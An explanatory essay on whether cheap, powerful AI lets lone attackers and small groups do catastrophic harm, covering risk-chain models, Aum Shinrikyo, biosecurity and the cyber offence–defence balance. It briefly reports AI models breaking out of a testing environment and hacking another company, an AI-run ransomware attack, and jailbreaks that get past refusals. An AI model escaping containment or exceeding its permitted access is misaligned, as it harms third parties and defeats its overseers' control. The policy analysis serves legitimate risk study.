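# Small actors with powerful AI: whether it favours attackers, and what compute controls and international rules can do about it

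## What is the worry about small actors and powerful AI?

AI models can write software, find security flaws in it and help a beginner work out why a laboratory procedure has failed. Companies rent them out cheaply, and anyone can download some of the better ones for free. Most people use them for ordinary work, but governments and security researchers worry that the same abilities could let one person or a handful of people do damage that once took the staff and budget of a state, such as shutting down a power grid or releasing an engineered virus. Proposed remedies range from tracking the chips that AI runs on to stockpiling protective masks. These proposals often conflict, partly because they are meant to stop different kinds of attackers.

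### Who the small actors are

A small actor is an individual or small group without the money, staff or infrastructure of a state or large company. The related terms "non-state actor" and "rogue actor" are broader. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, the opening essay of an exchange between American and Chinese specialists, counts individuals, terrorist networks and criminal organisations as non-state actors, and some of those organisations are large. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, use "rogue actors" to mean terrorist groups and small pariah states, but a pariah state with a corps of hackers is not a small actor.

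The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, sorts attackers who might steal an AI model into five rough tiers, which Zhang (2026) summarises in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. The lowest tier is amateurs. The second is a single person who knows information security and has a few weeks, personal equipment and up to $10,000. The third is crime syndicates and insiders, and the top two are the world's leading hacking institutions. Small actors fall into the bottom two tiers and part of the third.

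Small actors also differ in motive. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worries most about lone individuals. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that one person seldom has both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose. There are exceptions, such as the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, but they are rare. Amodei fears that AI will give an expert's ability to a "disturbed loner" who already has the motive.

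Terrorist groups are patient and have some organisation. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 or 14 people (counts differ) with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Criminal groups want money, which limits what they will do. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of attacks that plant hidden behaviour in AI systems, leaves criminals off its list of leading suspects because ransomware and data theft are more profitable. Gangs that depend on ransoms also have some reason to leave their victims able to pay.

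The careless developer intends no harm, but might publish a model without safeguards or run an AI agent (a model that takes actions on its own) with too few limits. OpenAI is a large company, but it provided an example in July 2026, when its models broke out of a testing environment and hacked another AI company, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. Threats of punishment do little to deter someone who expects nothing to go wrong.

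Governments can threaten or bargain with each other because each has territory and an economy to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy on this. They argue that rival powers can restrain each other's intentions by threatening sabotage, but that rogue actors are less predictable, so the remaining option is to limit what they are able to do. This contrast is a little too simple. Terrorist organisations also fear retaliation, as *AI Integrity* points out, and Qi Haotian, replying to Chan in the same exchange, observes that models, talent and cloud services constantly move between state and non-state actors. Amodei thinks the danger of states and other large actors using AI to seize power is probably greater than the danger from small groups, so restricting small actors in a way that concentrates AI in a few hands could make the larger problem worse.

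AI companies are vague about whom they fear. Zhang reviewed the safety policies of twelve leading developers. Magic, a coding company, describes a malicious computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Amazon's policy on biological and similar weapons mentions only "a non-subject matter expert", and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker. This vagueness matters for safety testing, because a model's failure to help a novice is weak evidence that it would fail to help a team of graduates. Major developers of downloadable models, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, have published very little on the subject, although they lose all control over who uses their models once they release them.

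### How a small actor gets a capable model

Making an AI model and using it have very different costs. Training uses a mass of examples to repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Inference is running the finished model. Both use computing power, or compute, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips and hours. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts. But the trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy can run or change the model without paying to train it again.

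A developer therefore has to decide who gets a model's weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers use the model through a service, while anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Small actors can get access to a powerful model in four ways.

The easiest way for a small actor to get powerful AI is to use a company's service like any other customer. Chan puts the price of access to frontier models, the most capable at a given time, at several hundred dollars. Because the weights stay on the company's computers, the company can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use it and close accounts. Some users get round refusals with specially worded requests (jailbreaks), so Anthropic runs an extra filter that blocks answers about biological weapons. Amodei says this filter accounts for close to 5% of the running costs of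 some models. People can also get into restricted services without permission. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos, a model it thought capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks, to a limited number of companies for testing. A handful of people from a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), though they reportedly did not use it for cybersecurity purposes. They had access to the service, which Anthropic could cut off, but no copy of the weights.

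Once someone downloads a model's open weights, the company that released it no longer controls how it is used. The user can run the model unmonitored on a private or rented machine and retrain it until it stops refusing requests. Hosting sites can delete a dangerous model, which hinders casual users but does not remove copies that people have already saved. Bengio and colleagues call open-weight releases irreversible for this reason. They also estimated in early 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

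A small actor can also adapt a model or train one. Adapting a model, or fine-tuning it, means training a finished model further on a modest set of new examples. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service that they supervise, but anyone can fine-tune a model with open weights without permission. Small actors can't afford to train a frontier model from scratch at present prices. Distillation is a shortcut in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. The NSA (the American signals intelligence agency) and two other agencies warned in September 2026 that China-based companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. Those companies are not small actors, but if they publish the weights of the resulting models, small actors benefit too.

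The last way is to use stolen weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres might not withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Few small actors are that sophisticated. Google DeepMind's safety policy, which Zhang quotes, says that the people who would gain most from a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are unlikely to pose much of a threat of stealing its weights. A small actor is more likely to get weights that have leaked after a state or an insider stole them.

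The controls that Hendrycks and colleagues propose match these routes fairly closely. Their "AI security" means safeguards that stop a model from helping with attacks, "information security" means guarding the weights, and "compute security" means knowing where advanced chips are and keeping them from rogue actors. Once a developer has published a model's weights, guarding them no longer helps and users can remove the safeguards, so the need for chips is the only one of these barriers left for a small actor.

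### The argument for restricting access

The case for such controls is an argument in steps. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, gives a compact version of it, and does so in order to reject the ending. With two of the points that Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, lists merged and another split, it runs:

1. Advanced AI will make it much easier for malicious people to do massive harm, for example by hacking critical infrastructure or releasing new biological weapons.
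2. There are enough such people that some will try.
3. Present defences would not reliably stop them.
4. A single success could be catastrophic, with thousands or even millions of deaths.
5. Therefore the only way to manage the risk is to prevent widespread access to these models.

Official opinion has moved towards premise 1. In *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), published by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) say that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors". Lower barriers are still some way from massive harm. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which reviews abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, finds that attackers mainly use AI to speed up familiar work, though it also records a ransomware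 operation in July 2026 that a language model carried out entirely. The premise can be tested against the record of cyberattacks, experiments in biology, and the speed at which dangerous abilities reach small actors.

History partly supports premise 2. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) separates the rate at which groups attempt catastrophic attacks from the rate at which they succeed, and quotes the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, on the "unnerving track record" of non-state groups that have attempted biological attacks with limited success. Past failures may have discouraged other groups, in which case AI would raise both rates. Amodei thinks the best objection is that people with the motive may never use the means, because a biological attack might take months of patient work, could well infect the attacker, and does not suit the military fantasies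 of many violent people. He would bet against an attack happening immediately once one becomes widely possible. But he answers that terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers did have the patience, and that across millions of people and several years, the motive has to appear only once. Whether that answer is good enough depends on when many weak actors together pose more danger than a few strong ones.

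Premise 3 is a claim about the offence–defence balance, which compares what an attacker must spend to do a given harm with what a defender must spend to prevent it. AI changes both amounts, so the premise depends on which side it helps more. Premise 4 is much stronger for biology than for computers. A pathogen spreads by itself. Amodei takes both threats seriously, but he considers cyberattacks much less likely to kill people and thinks defenders have some hope of keeping up with them. The evidence from the two fields therefore has to be weighed separately here too.

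The conclusion does not follow from the premises alone, because they show that something has to change but not whether restriction or anything else would work. Toner accepts all four premises and still thinks the fifth step, the conclusion, is probably wrong. Judging that step requires knowing how well controls on computing power and model release would hold, what international rules can do about people who have not signed them, and whether the same effort would achieve more if put into defences.

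### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Toner's objection rests on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns whichever models are the most capable at the time. These models are trained on giant computing clusters that may hold hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, and one such target is to limit how many organisations can build those clusters. Because a frontier target moves with the frontier, the activity it covers stays expensive and therefore fairly easy to see. A fixed-capability target concerns one level of ability, wherever the frontier is. Toner's example is the ability to help a novice hack the American power grid. The first model to reach that level may be very expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls steeply. She writes that a task that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop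 only a couple of years later.

Misuse by small actors requires a fixed level of AI capability, because a terrorist needs only a model good enough for the attack, not the best one in the world. Toner illustrates the consequence by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would grow more invasive and less effective every year. The real uranium requirement has not shrunk like this, so the nuclear precedent that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on may not apply to AI. By the same reasoning, export controls on chips can restrict who trains frontier models but are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement.

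Some people reply that the frontier is what matters, because defenders with the newest models can beat attackers with older ones. Toner grants that this can partly work in some cases. But defenders must have started using the newer models in time, and a hospital or water company may not have.

There are three broad answers to the worry. The first is to restrict access. Hendrycks and colleagues would keep weaponisable AI from rogue actors much as states keep fissile material from them. The second is to focus on defence, because, as *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (Stimson Center, 2026) warns, effort spent on keeping models from bad actors may draw money and attention away from repairing weak infrastructure. The third is to restrict access briefly and use the time before an ability spreads, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare defences.

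## When are many weak actors more dangerous than a few strong ones?

A lone attacker is far less likely than a government to cause a catastrophe, but there are about 200 governments and 8 billion individuals. Whether individuals together pose the greater danger depends on how small each one's chance of causing a catastrophe is and how much AI raises it.

### Adding up small chances

Suppose that N actors each have the same chance, p, of carrying out a catastrophic attack in a given year, and that they act independently. Each fails with probability 1 − p, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

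1 − (1 − p)^N

Ten states that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding in a given year create a total yearly risk of about 1%, and so do 100,000 individuals with a 1 in 10 million chance each. When the risk is this small, it is roughly the number of actors (N) times each actor's yearly chance of success (p). Giving the ability to ten times as many people therefore raises the risk about as much as making each person ten times as likely to succeed. A yearly risk of 1% becomes a risk of about 40% over 50 years.

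The two groups are equally dangerous in this example, but they call for different responses. Persuading one of the ten states to give up its weapons programme removes a tenth of the risk from states, while arresting one of the 100,000 individuals removes almost none of the risk from individuals, unless the police happen to arrest someone who would have carried out an attack.

Real attackers are not fully independent, because a single new tool can help all of them at once. Suppose that none of the same 100,000 people can succeed in 999 years out of 1,000, but that in the remaining year a newly released AI model gives each of them a 1 in 10,000 chance. The average chance per person is still 1 in 10 million. The risk of any attack in a given year falls from 1% to 0.1%, but in the bad year there would be about ten attacks. A long period without attacks is then weaker evidence that the danger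 is low than it would be if attackers were independent.

The formula also treats every success as equally harmful. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* therefore multiplies its rates of attempts and successes by a third factor, the harm each success does. It judges that AI help with planning will probably raise both rates, but calls a rise in harm per success only "a realistic possibility" because physical obstacles remain. These judgements are only about the direction of change, and the rises could be small.

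Severity matters because a few attacks do most of the harm. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses an estimate from past chemical and biological terrorism that an attack killing ten times as many people is about a third as likely. If so, each tenfold increase in an attack's size roughly triples the expected deaths, and the rare, very large attacks account for most of them. Extending the pattern gives any one attack about a 1 in 70,000 chance of killing more than 5 billion people, though the paper calls this extrapolation naive. A thousand people who can each poison a few others may therefore be less dangerous than one who can start a pandemic.

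### The risk chain

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model a biological attack as a chain of N steps from intention to release. The attacker must complete every step, so p is the product of the chances of completing each one. They assume that the chance of completing a step follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays near zero for weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty for strong ones. They also assume that power follows a power law, so weak actors are very common and each doubling of power makes actors rarer by a constant factor.

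Sandberg and Nelson find that if an attack happened, it would probably come from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps an attack requires falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

A simplified version with two kinds of actor shows why the change is so sudden. Suppose one strong actor completes each step with probability 0.9, 100,000 weak actors each do so with probability 0.1, and each actor tries once.

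| Steps in the chain | Average successes among 100,000 weak actors | Average successes by one strong actor | Share due to weak actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 2% |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 16% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.59 | 63% |
| 4 | 10 | 0.66 | 94% |

Removing a step makes a weak actor ten times as likely to succeed but barely helps a strong one. Going from six steps to five is enough to make the likely culprit a weak actor instead of a strong one.

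AI could remove a step by doing it for the user, or it could make every step somewhat easier. In the second case, modest gains multiply across the steps. If AI raises a weak actor's chance at each of six steps from 0.1 to 0.3, the chance of completing all six rises from 1 in a million to about 1 in 1,400, which is 729 (3⁶) times higher. The strong actor cannot gain nearly as much, because even certainty at every step would less than double its chance of success.

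The factor of 729 depends on AI helping at every step. If AI triples the chance of success at five steps but doesn't help with the sixth, the factor is 243. If only one in a million weak actors can complete the sixth step, even perfect help with the other five leaves them with a one-in-a-million chance. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, too, the hardest step is the main limit on what an actor can do when the steps are unequal. So if a safety test finds large gains on several steps, we still know little about the overall risk until someone has also measured the hardest one.

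Multiplying average success rates can also understate the danger from weak actors. If a tenth of them succeed at every step and the rest at none, the average success rate is 0.1 per step. Multiplying that across six steps gives a figure of 1 in a million completing them all, when a tenth would. Sandberg and Nelson's model partly allows for this, because an actor's power affects every step, but any estimate based on the "typical" amateur leaves out the unusually capable ones who matter most.

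### Bostrom's easy nukes

The risk chain gives the odds of success for people who try. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if almost anyone who tried could succeed. He imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that a nuclear bomb needed only glass, metal and a battery. Governments could ban the research and confiscate glass and batteries, but other scientists would rediscover the secret or leak it, and people would have hidden some of the materials. In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under constant police surveillance. He thinks we were lucky that a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.

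Bostrom generalises the story into the hypothesis that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from acting illegally, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary as widely as they do now. By devastation he means at least 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

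His argument depends on what he calls the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He reasons that any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to use such a weapon, out of hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity. If enough people have the means, someone will therefore use it. The first attack would also give other people the idea, which is another reason attackers are not independent.

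The more harm a weapon does, the harder it can be to build and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines a bomb that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build. Most cities would probably survive, because destroying civilisation would take hundreds of successful teams. If the same five people could instead make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, one success would be enough, and he expects that civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

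Powerful actors, by contrast, are dangerous when ordinary motives favour attacking, for instance if each side fears that the other will strike first. Bostrom notes that a handful of nuclear-armed states would be no great worry if only one in a million leaders would ever choose to launch a nuclear first strike. A few strong actors are therefore the greater danger when their situation gives normal people a reason to attack, and many weak actors are the greater danger when the ability to attack has spread so widely that even very rare motives turn up among those who have it.

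Biological weapons better fit the case where many weak actors are the greater danger. The Soviet Union had a very large programme, but the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) considers states unlikely to mount large biological attacks in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. AI mainly changes the ability to attack, so it makes more difference to some individuals who have a reason to attack but can't than to states, which already can but have little reason to.

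The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that nobody has produced a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or hacking. This is a fair objection to claims that the trend has already begun, but a weaker one to predictions about AI, because a record of past attacks would not show the increase until the ability had already spread.

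### How often intent and skill coincide

Bostrom's residual may exist but be too small to matter. Very few terrorists have sought mass killing, since most want something from the society they attack, such as a change in its abortion law, that a plague would not help them get. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) describes those who aim at human extinction or the collapse of civilisation as a small and distinct subset.

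Kallenborn and Ackerman answer the objection much as Bostrom does, arguing that among roughly 8 billion people, at least a handful almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. But they add that an attack on that scale is currently much harder for one person than for a group, whose members usually have to share the motive. Private despair or delusion does not spread easily to colleagues, so the group needs an ideology, and few ideologies would supply that motive. They list three: the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed to make way for a better one, extreme environmentalism, and a form of utilitarianism in which ending all life is the surest way to end suffering. They know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted the last.

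AI could weaken this limit by replacing some accomplices. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* observes that an attacker who plans with an AI model gets adaptable guidance like a human adviser's while keeping the secrecy of working alone. The attacker does not have to win anyone over to a cause to get this help, at least if the model's safeguards fail or someone has removed them.

The danger depends on how many people have both the motive and the skill to kill on a huge scale. To take invented numbers, if 1 person in a million had the motive, there would be 8,000 such people in the world. If 1 person in 100,000 had the skill, and skill had nothing to do with motive, most likely none of the 8,000 would have it. If AI gave the skill to 1 person in 100, about 80 would. The true overlap today is probably smaller than chance would produce because, as Amodei argues, people with the training tend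 to have careers and a lot to lose. A tool that supplied the skill without the years of training would remove that protection too, so the number of dangerous people could grow faster than the number of skilled ones.

Occasionally, one person has had both the intent to attack and the skill to do it. *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism* attributes the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and newsrooms in 2001 to a very highly trained researcher at the country's leading biodefence laboratory. After Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack and the anthrax letters, several public figures predicted mass-casualty terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. It had not happened by the time the review appeared, about 25 years after Aum was active.

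The 25 years without an attack are strong evidence against a high annual risk, but not against a low one. If the risk had been 20% a year, the chance of going that long without an attack would have been under half of 1%, so the most alarming forecasts were very probably wrong. If it had been 1% a year, the chance would have been 78%, so we can't use the record to distinguish a 1% risk from one of nearly zero. The record also comes from a time when attackers had no AI to help them. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term, but existential harm would be far worse than the thousands or millions of deaths in Toner's version of the worry.

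### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had both a motive and substantial resources. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that by 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. The cult had far more money and staff than most small actors. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, had long predicted an apocalypse, and seems to have decided to start one after the cult won very few votes in Japan's 1990 parliamentary election.

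The cult's biological attacks all failed. CFR, an American foreign policy institute, cites a count of at least nine attempts. The cult murdered several people by ordinary means, but its only mass attacks that killed anyone used the nerve agent sarin. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led interviews with the cult's members, blamed a lack of practical skill, saying that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". The cult had money and a virologist, but they did not make up for that lack. Trials of biological uplift try to measure how far AI can.

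Bleek finds the case both reassuring and worrying. Biological terrorism is harder than popular accounts suggest, and Aum would probably have failed at later steps even if it had passed the ones where it went wrong. But much of the failure came from the cult's own bungling, which another group might avoid. Aum also kept trying despite repeated failure, and then moved to weapons that worked.

The case also shows that fewer people need to share the motive than Kallenborn and Ackerman's argument might suggest. Roughly a dozen members of the inner circle committed the crimes. Ordinary members helped staff the weapons facilities, apparently often without knowing what the facilities were for.

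Fear of being stopped can deter even people who may not fear punishment because they expect to die or to be saved. When police arrested three of Aum's leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult took it as a sign of a coming raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not revive the biological work until 1992. The police did not know their arrests had had this effect. They also missed a later chance to discover the cult's work. When neighbours complained of a foul smell from a cult building, officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Avoiding discovery is one more step an attacker must complete, and its difficulty depends on how closely the authorities are looking. With 100,000 suspects instead of one large cult, they could look at each much less closely.

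### One step harder than all the rest

*Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (Montague, 2023) reworks the risk chain and places nearly all the difficulty in one step. Montague argues that to cause a global catastrophe, an engineered organism must be new to defenders and spread by itself. The difficult step is finding out whether it would spread outside a laboratory. That depends mostly on the environment and very little on the organism, so neither better biology nor a cleverer AI can calculate the answer from the design. The designer would have to run expensive tests and repeat them after every change. Montague estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones.

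If Montague is right that the main obstacle is repeated design and testing, cheaper equipment and better advice hardly matter, because they help with other steps. Individuals and very small groups lack the resources for this work, and nobody does it by accident. States have the resources, but they mostly avoid biological weapons because they have easier ways to make war. That leaves organisations large enough to pay for the testing, small enough to escape notice and malicious enough to want the result. His leading example is Aum. Montague would therefore spend less effort on restricting access to biotechnology and more on intelligence work to detect large, secret programmes.

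Montague says Sandberg and Nelson concluded that biohackers and disgruntled students together pose most of the danger. In their abstract, they say this only about short chains of steps, and they say the reverse about long ones. The two papers are closer than he suggests, because his argument is a special case of their finding that the hardest step sets the limit.

The weak point in Montague's argument is his estimate of the obstacle's size. He offers his model "in the absence of empirical data", and his figures for difficulty are judgements. His conclusion also covers only new organisms with global effects. He accepts that an attacker could use a known disease, whose effects would be smaller because doctors already understand it, and he says that crops and livestock may be an exception to the model. An attack that fell far short of a global catastrophe could still kill a great many people.

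GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses past cases and expert judgement to estimate the risk from lone attackers under less demanding assumptions. It assumes that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The estimate is only as reliable as its assumption about what AI does for graduates, but it shows how lone attackers could pose a serious risk even if nobody designs the kind of organism Montague has in mind.

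Nelson, who co-authored the 2020 model, and Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, have since argued in TIME that AI safety work focuses too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglects other threats, including states and terrorist groups. Their argument fits the risk chain as long as an attack still requires many steps. A group like Aum, which has money and staff but lacks a few skills, needs less help than a novice working alone, so AI would probably make such a group dangerous first.

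## What decides whether AI helps attackers more than defenders?

Defenders can use AI too. If it helps them as much as it helps attackers, cheap AI won't necessarily make small actors more dangerous. Researchers try to predict which side will gain more by using the offence–defence balance, an idea from the study of war. Most of their work is about cyberattacks, and it is better at explaining what shifts the balance than at showing which side now has the advantage.

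### From armies to computer networks

The political scientist Robert Jervis began the modern research on the balance between attack and defence in 1978. He argued that when attacking is easier than defending, states fear each other more and have more reason to strike first. A standard example is the First World War, before which machine guns and barbed wire had made territory much harder to capture. Scholars often say that the European powers had not noticed this change and so failed to foresee the long war of attrition.

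Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. They thought critics had exaggerated how hard this is to measure, but a commentary from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, describes a field confused about how to measure the balance and even about which variables matter.

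The theory also needs adjusting before it fits small actors. Jervis and his successors mostly had rival states in mind, while a lone attacker has no territory to lose and can pick any of millions of targets. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, treat society as a whole as the defender. They list six factors that push an AI system towards harm or protection: what it can do, who can use it, how easily people can modify it, how it spreads, what safeguards it has, and the society around it. Most of these can help either side, so the list doesn't settle whether AI favours attackers. For example, a hospital's security staff and its attackers can both use a model that anyone can download.

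### Skill as well as technology

Long before current AI models, many officials believed that cyberspace favours attackers, because complicated systems have too many flaws for defenders to find them all first. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, accepts that defenders are unlikely to find every flaw first, but thinks this explains little about actual outcomes. In her view, defenders have mostly failed through bad management, and attackers have mostly succeeded because their goals were simpler. An organisation can make the same technology much safer by continually scanning for flaws and updating its software. She concludes that we can assess the balance only for a specific operation between specific opponents.

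Her main case is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment. She finds that it probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. Breaking into computers is fairly cheap, but damaging machinery in a chosen way requires knowing how it works, and engineers pass on much of that knowledge without writing it down. This is somewhat reassuring about small actors, who can't send spies into a plant to learn it. But Stuxnet is only one case, and it was unusually precise and secret. An attacker who just wants to cause a blackout might need to know less.

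If skill matters this much, AI should help most where it supplies a skill that one side lacks. Small attackers lack skilled staff, and so do small hospitals and water companies. But an attacker can start using a capable model immediately, while a hospital also needs a budget, someone to supervise the model and permission to change systems that patients depend on.

### Why more effort can help attackers first and defenders later

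Even if AI multiplies what attackers and defenders can do by the same amount, the balance between them can shift. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) explain why in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, using the example of a wall. A wall along half a border does little good, because the attacker can go round it, but a defender with twice the money can close the gap. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of this in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

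They apply the same reasoning to software flaws. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, and the chance of that is (N − D)/N. The number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is therefore, on average:

A × (N − D)/N

For a program with ten flaws and two equally good searchers, this gives:

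| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows about |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

Better tools help the attacker until the defender has found half the flaws, and after that they help the defender. The turning point is the same for a weaker attacker. Someone who finds only a quarter as many flaws as the defender has a quarter as many to use at each stage, but still does best when the defender has found half. So a small actor's chances against a large company depend heavily on how thoroughly the company has searched.

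The pattern holds only if the defender can cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible in missile defence, because no number of interceptors can form a solid wall around a ship. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping one missile, then on average one missile gets through when 10 are fired at 10 interceptors, and ten get through when 100 are fired at 100, so growth on both sides helps the attacker indefinitely.

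It is unclear whether software is more like the border or the ship. In *Tipping the Scales*, a CNAS report, Withers (2025) calls the number of flaws in complex software "effectively inexhaustible", at least as people write software now. If he is right, defenders could stay in the first half of the table for a long time. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) thinks that defenders using AI on a large scale might find and fix most flaws, or build more systems whose security they can prove mathematically.

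The table also assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender. In the extreme case, both find the same five and the attacker has nothing to use. Lohn gives an example that applies to attackers with older models. A defender's AI finds and blocks a million ways into a system, and an attacker's inferior AI finds a thousand. If each has drawn at random from a much larger pool, the attacker probably has at least one that the defender missed. If the better AI finds everything the worse one does, the attacker has none. Whether defenders with the newest models can beat attackers with older ones therefore depends largely on how much the discoveries of different models overlap, which researchers could measure.

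### Advantages claimed for defenders

Lohn collected nine arguments that cyberspace favours defenders and nine that it favours attackers, and asked how AI would affect each. He found no single answer. Most of the claimed advantages are real but hold only for some people or in some circumstances.

Defenders have an advantage because they control the systems under attack. They decide which systems connect to each other and who can use them, and they can keep backups and manual controls in case of an attack. Many organisations make poor use of this control because they lack experts. Lohn suggests that if expert-level AI became widely available, small organisations could protect themselves as well as the best-defended companies do, and might become harder targets than those companies because they have less to protect. AI could also weaken the defenders' advantage. An organisation that replaces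 its staff with AI agents gives attackers something new to deceive, and may have nobody left who can operate its systems manually.

Access to source code, the human-readable instructions that make up a program, also helps defenders, but mainly those who develop the software. A hospital usually can't read or correct the code in the equipment it buys, and when a developer publishes its code, attackers can search it too.

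Legal access to large amounts of compute helps defenders most inside their own networks, where they can run a large model openly. An intruder who did the same would risk being noticed. The advantage disappears when attackers can work elsewhere, for example by searching published code on their own machines. Withers adds that defenders have much more to search. Suppose, as an invented example, that a thorough AI search costs $10,000 per system. An attacker can choose one system and pay $10,000, but an organisation with 1,000 systems must pay $10 million to search them all. Withers reports that the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020. After two years at that rate, the attacker would pay $100 and the organisation $100,000. The organisation might then be able to afford a full search, but many more people could afford to attack it. The newest models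 remain expensive, and Withers expects their cost to favour mainly well-funded attackers, a group that excludes small actors.

Giving defenders first access to a new model, as Anthropic did when it offered Mythos to selected companies, gives them time to find flaws before attackers can. This head start lasts only until attackers get something comparable, and it protects users of the software those companies check, but not necessarily anyone else. Corsi and colleagues note that restricting access to a model also slows the spread of its defensive uses.

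### Advantages claimed for attackers

The common saying that an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while a defender must protect everything, is truest of criminals who will accept any victim. An attacker with a particular target usually has to get past several layers of defence, and a mistake at any of them can reveal the attack. AI helps criminals who will accept any victim because each attempt takes less effort, so even a method that rarely works is worth trying on thousands of targets.

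The need for skilled labour has also held attackers back. Withers writes that the most sophisticated operations often take months of preparation and thousands of hours of work, which helps explain why cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. He worries that AI able to carry out a whole attack would make such operations far more useful to states. Small actors might gain even more, since they have the fewest people. But Lohn points out that a single slow stage would still slow the whole attack.

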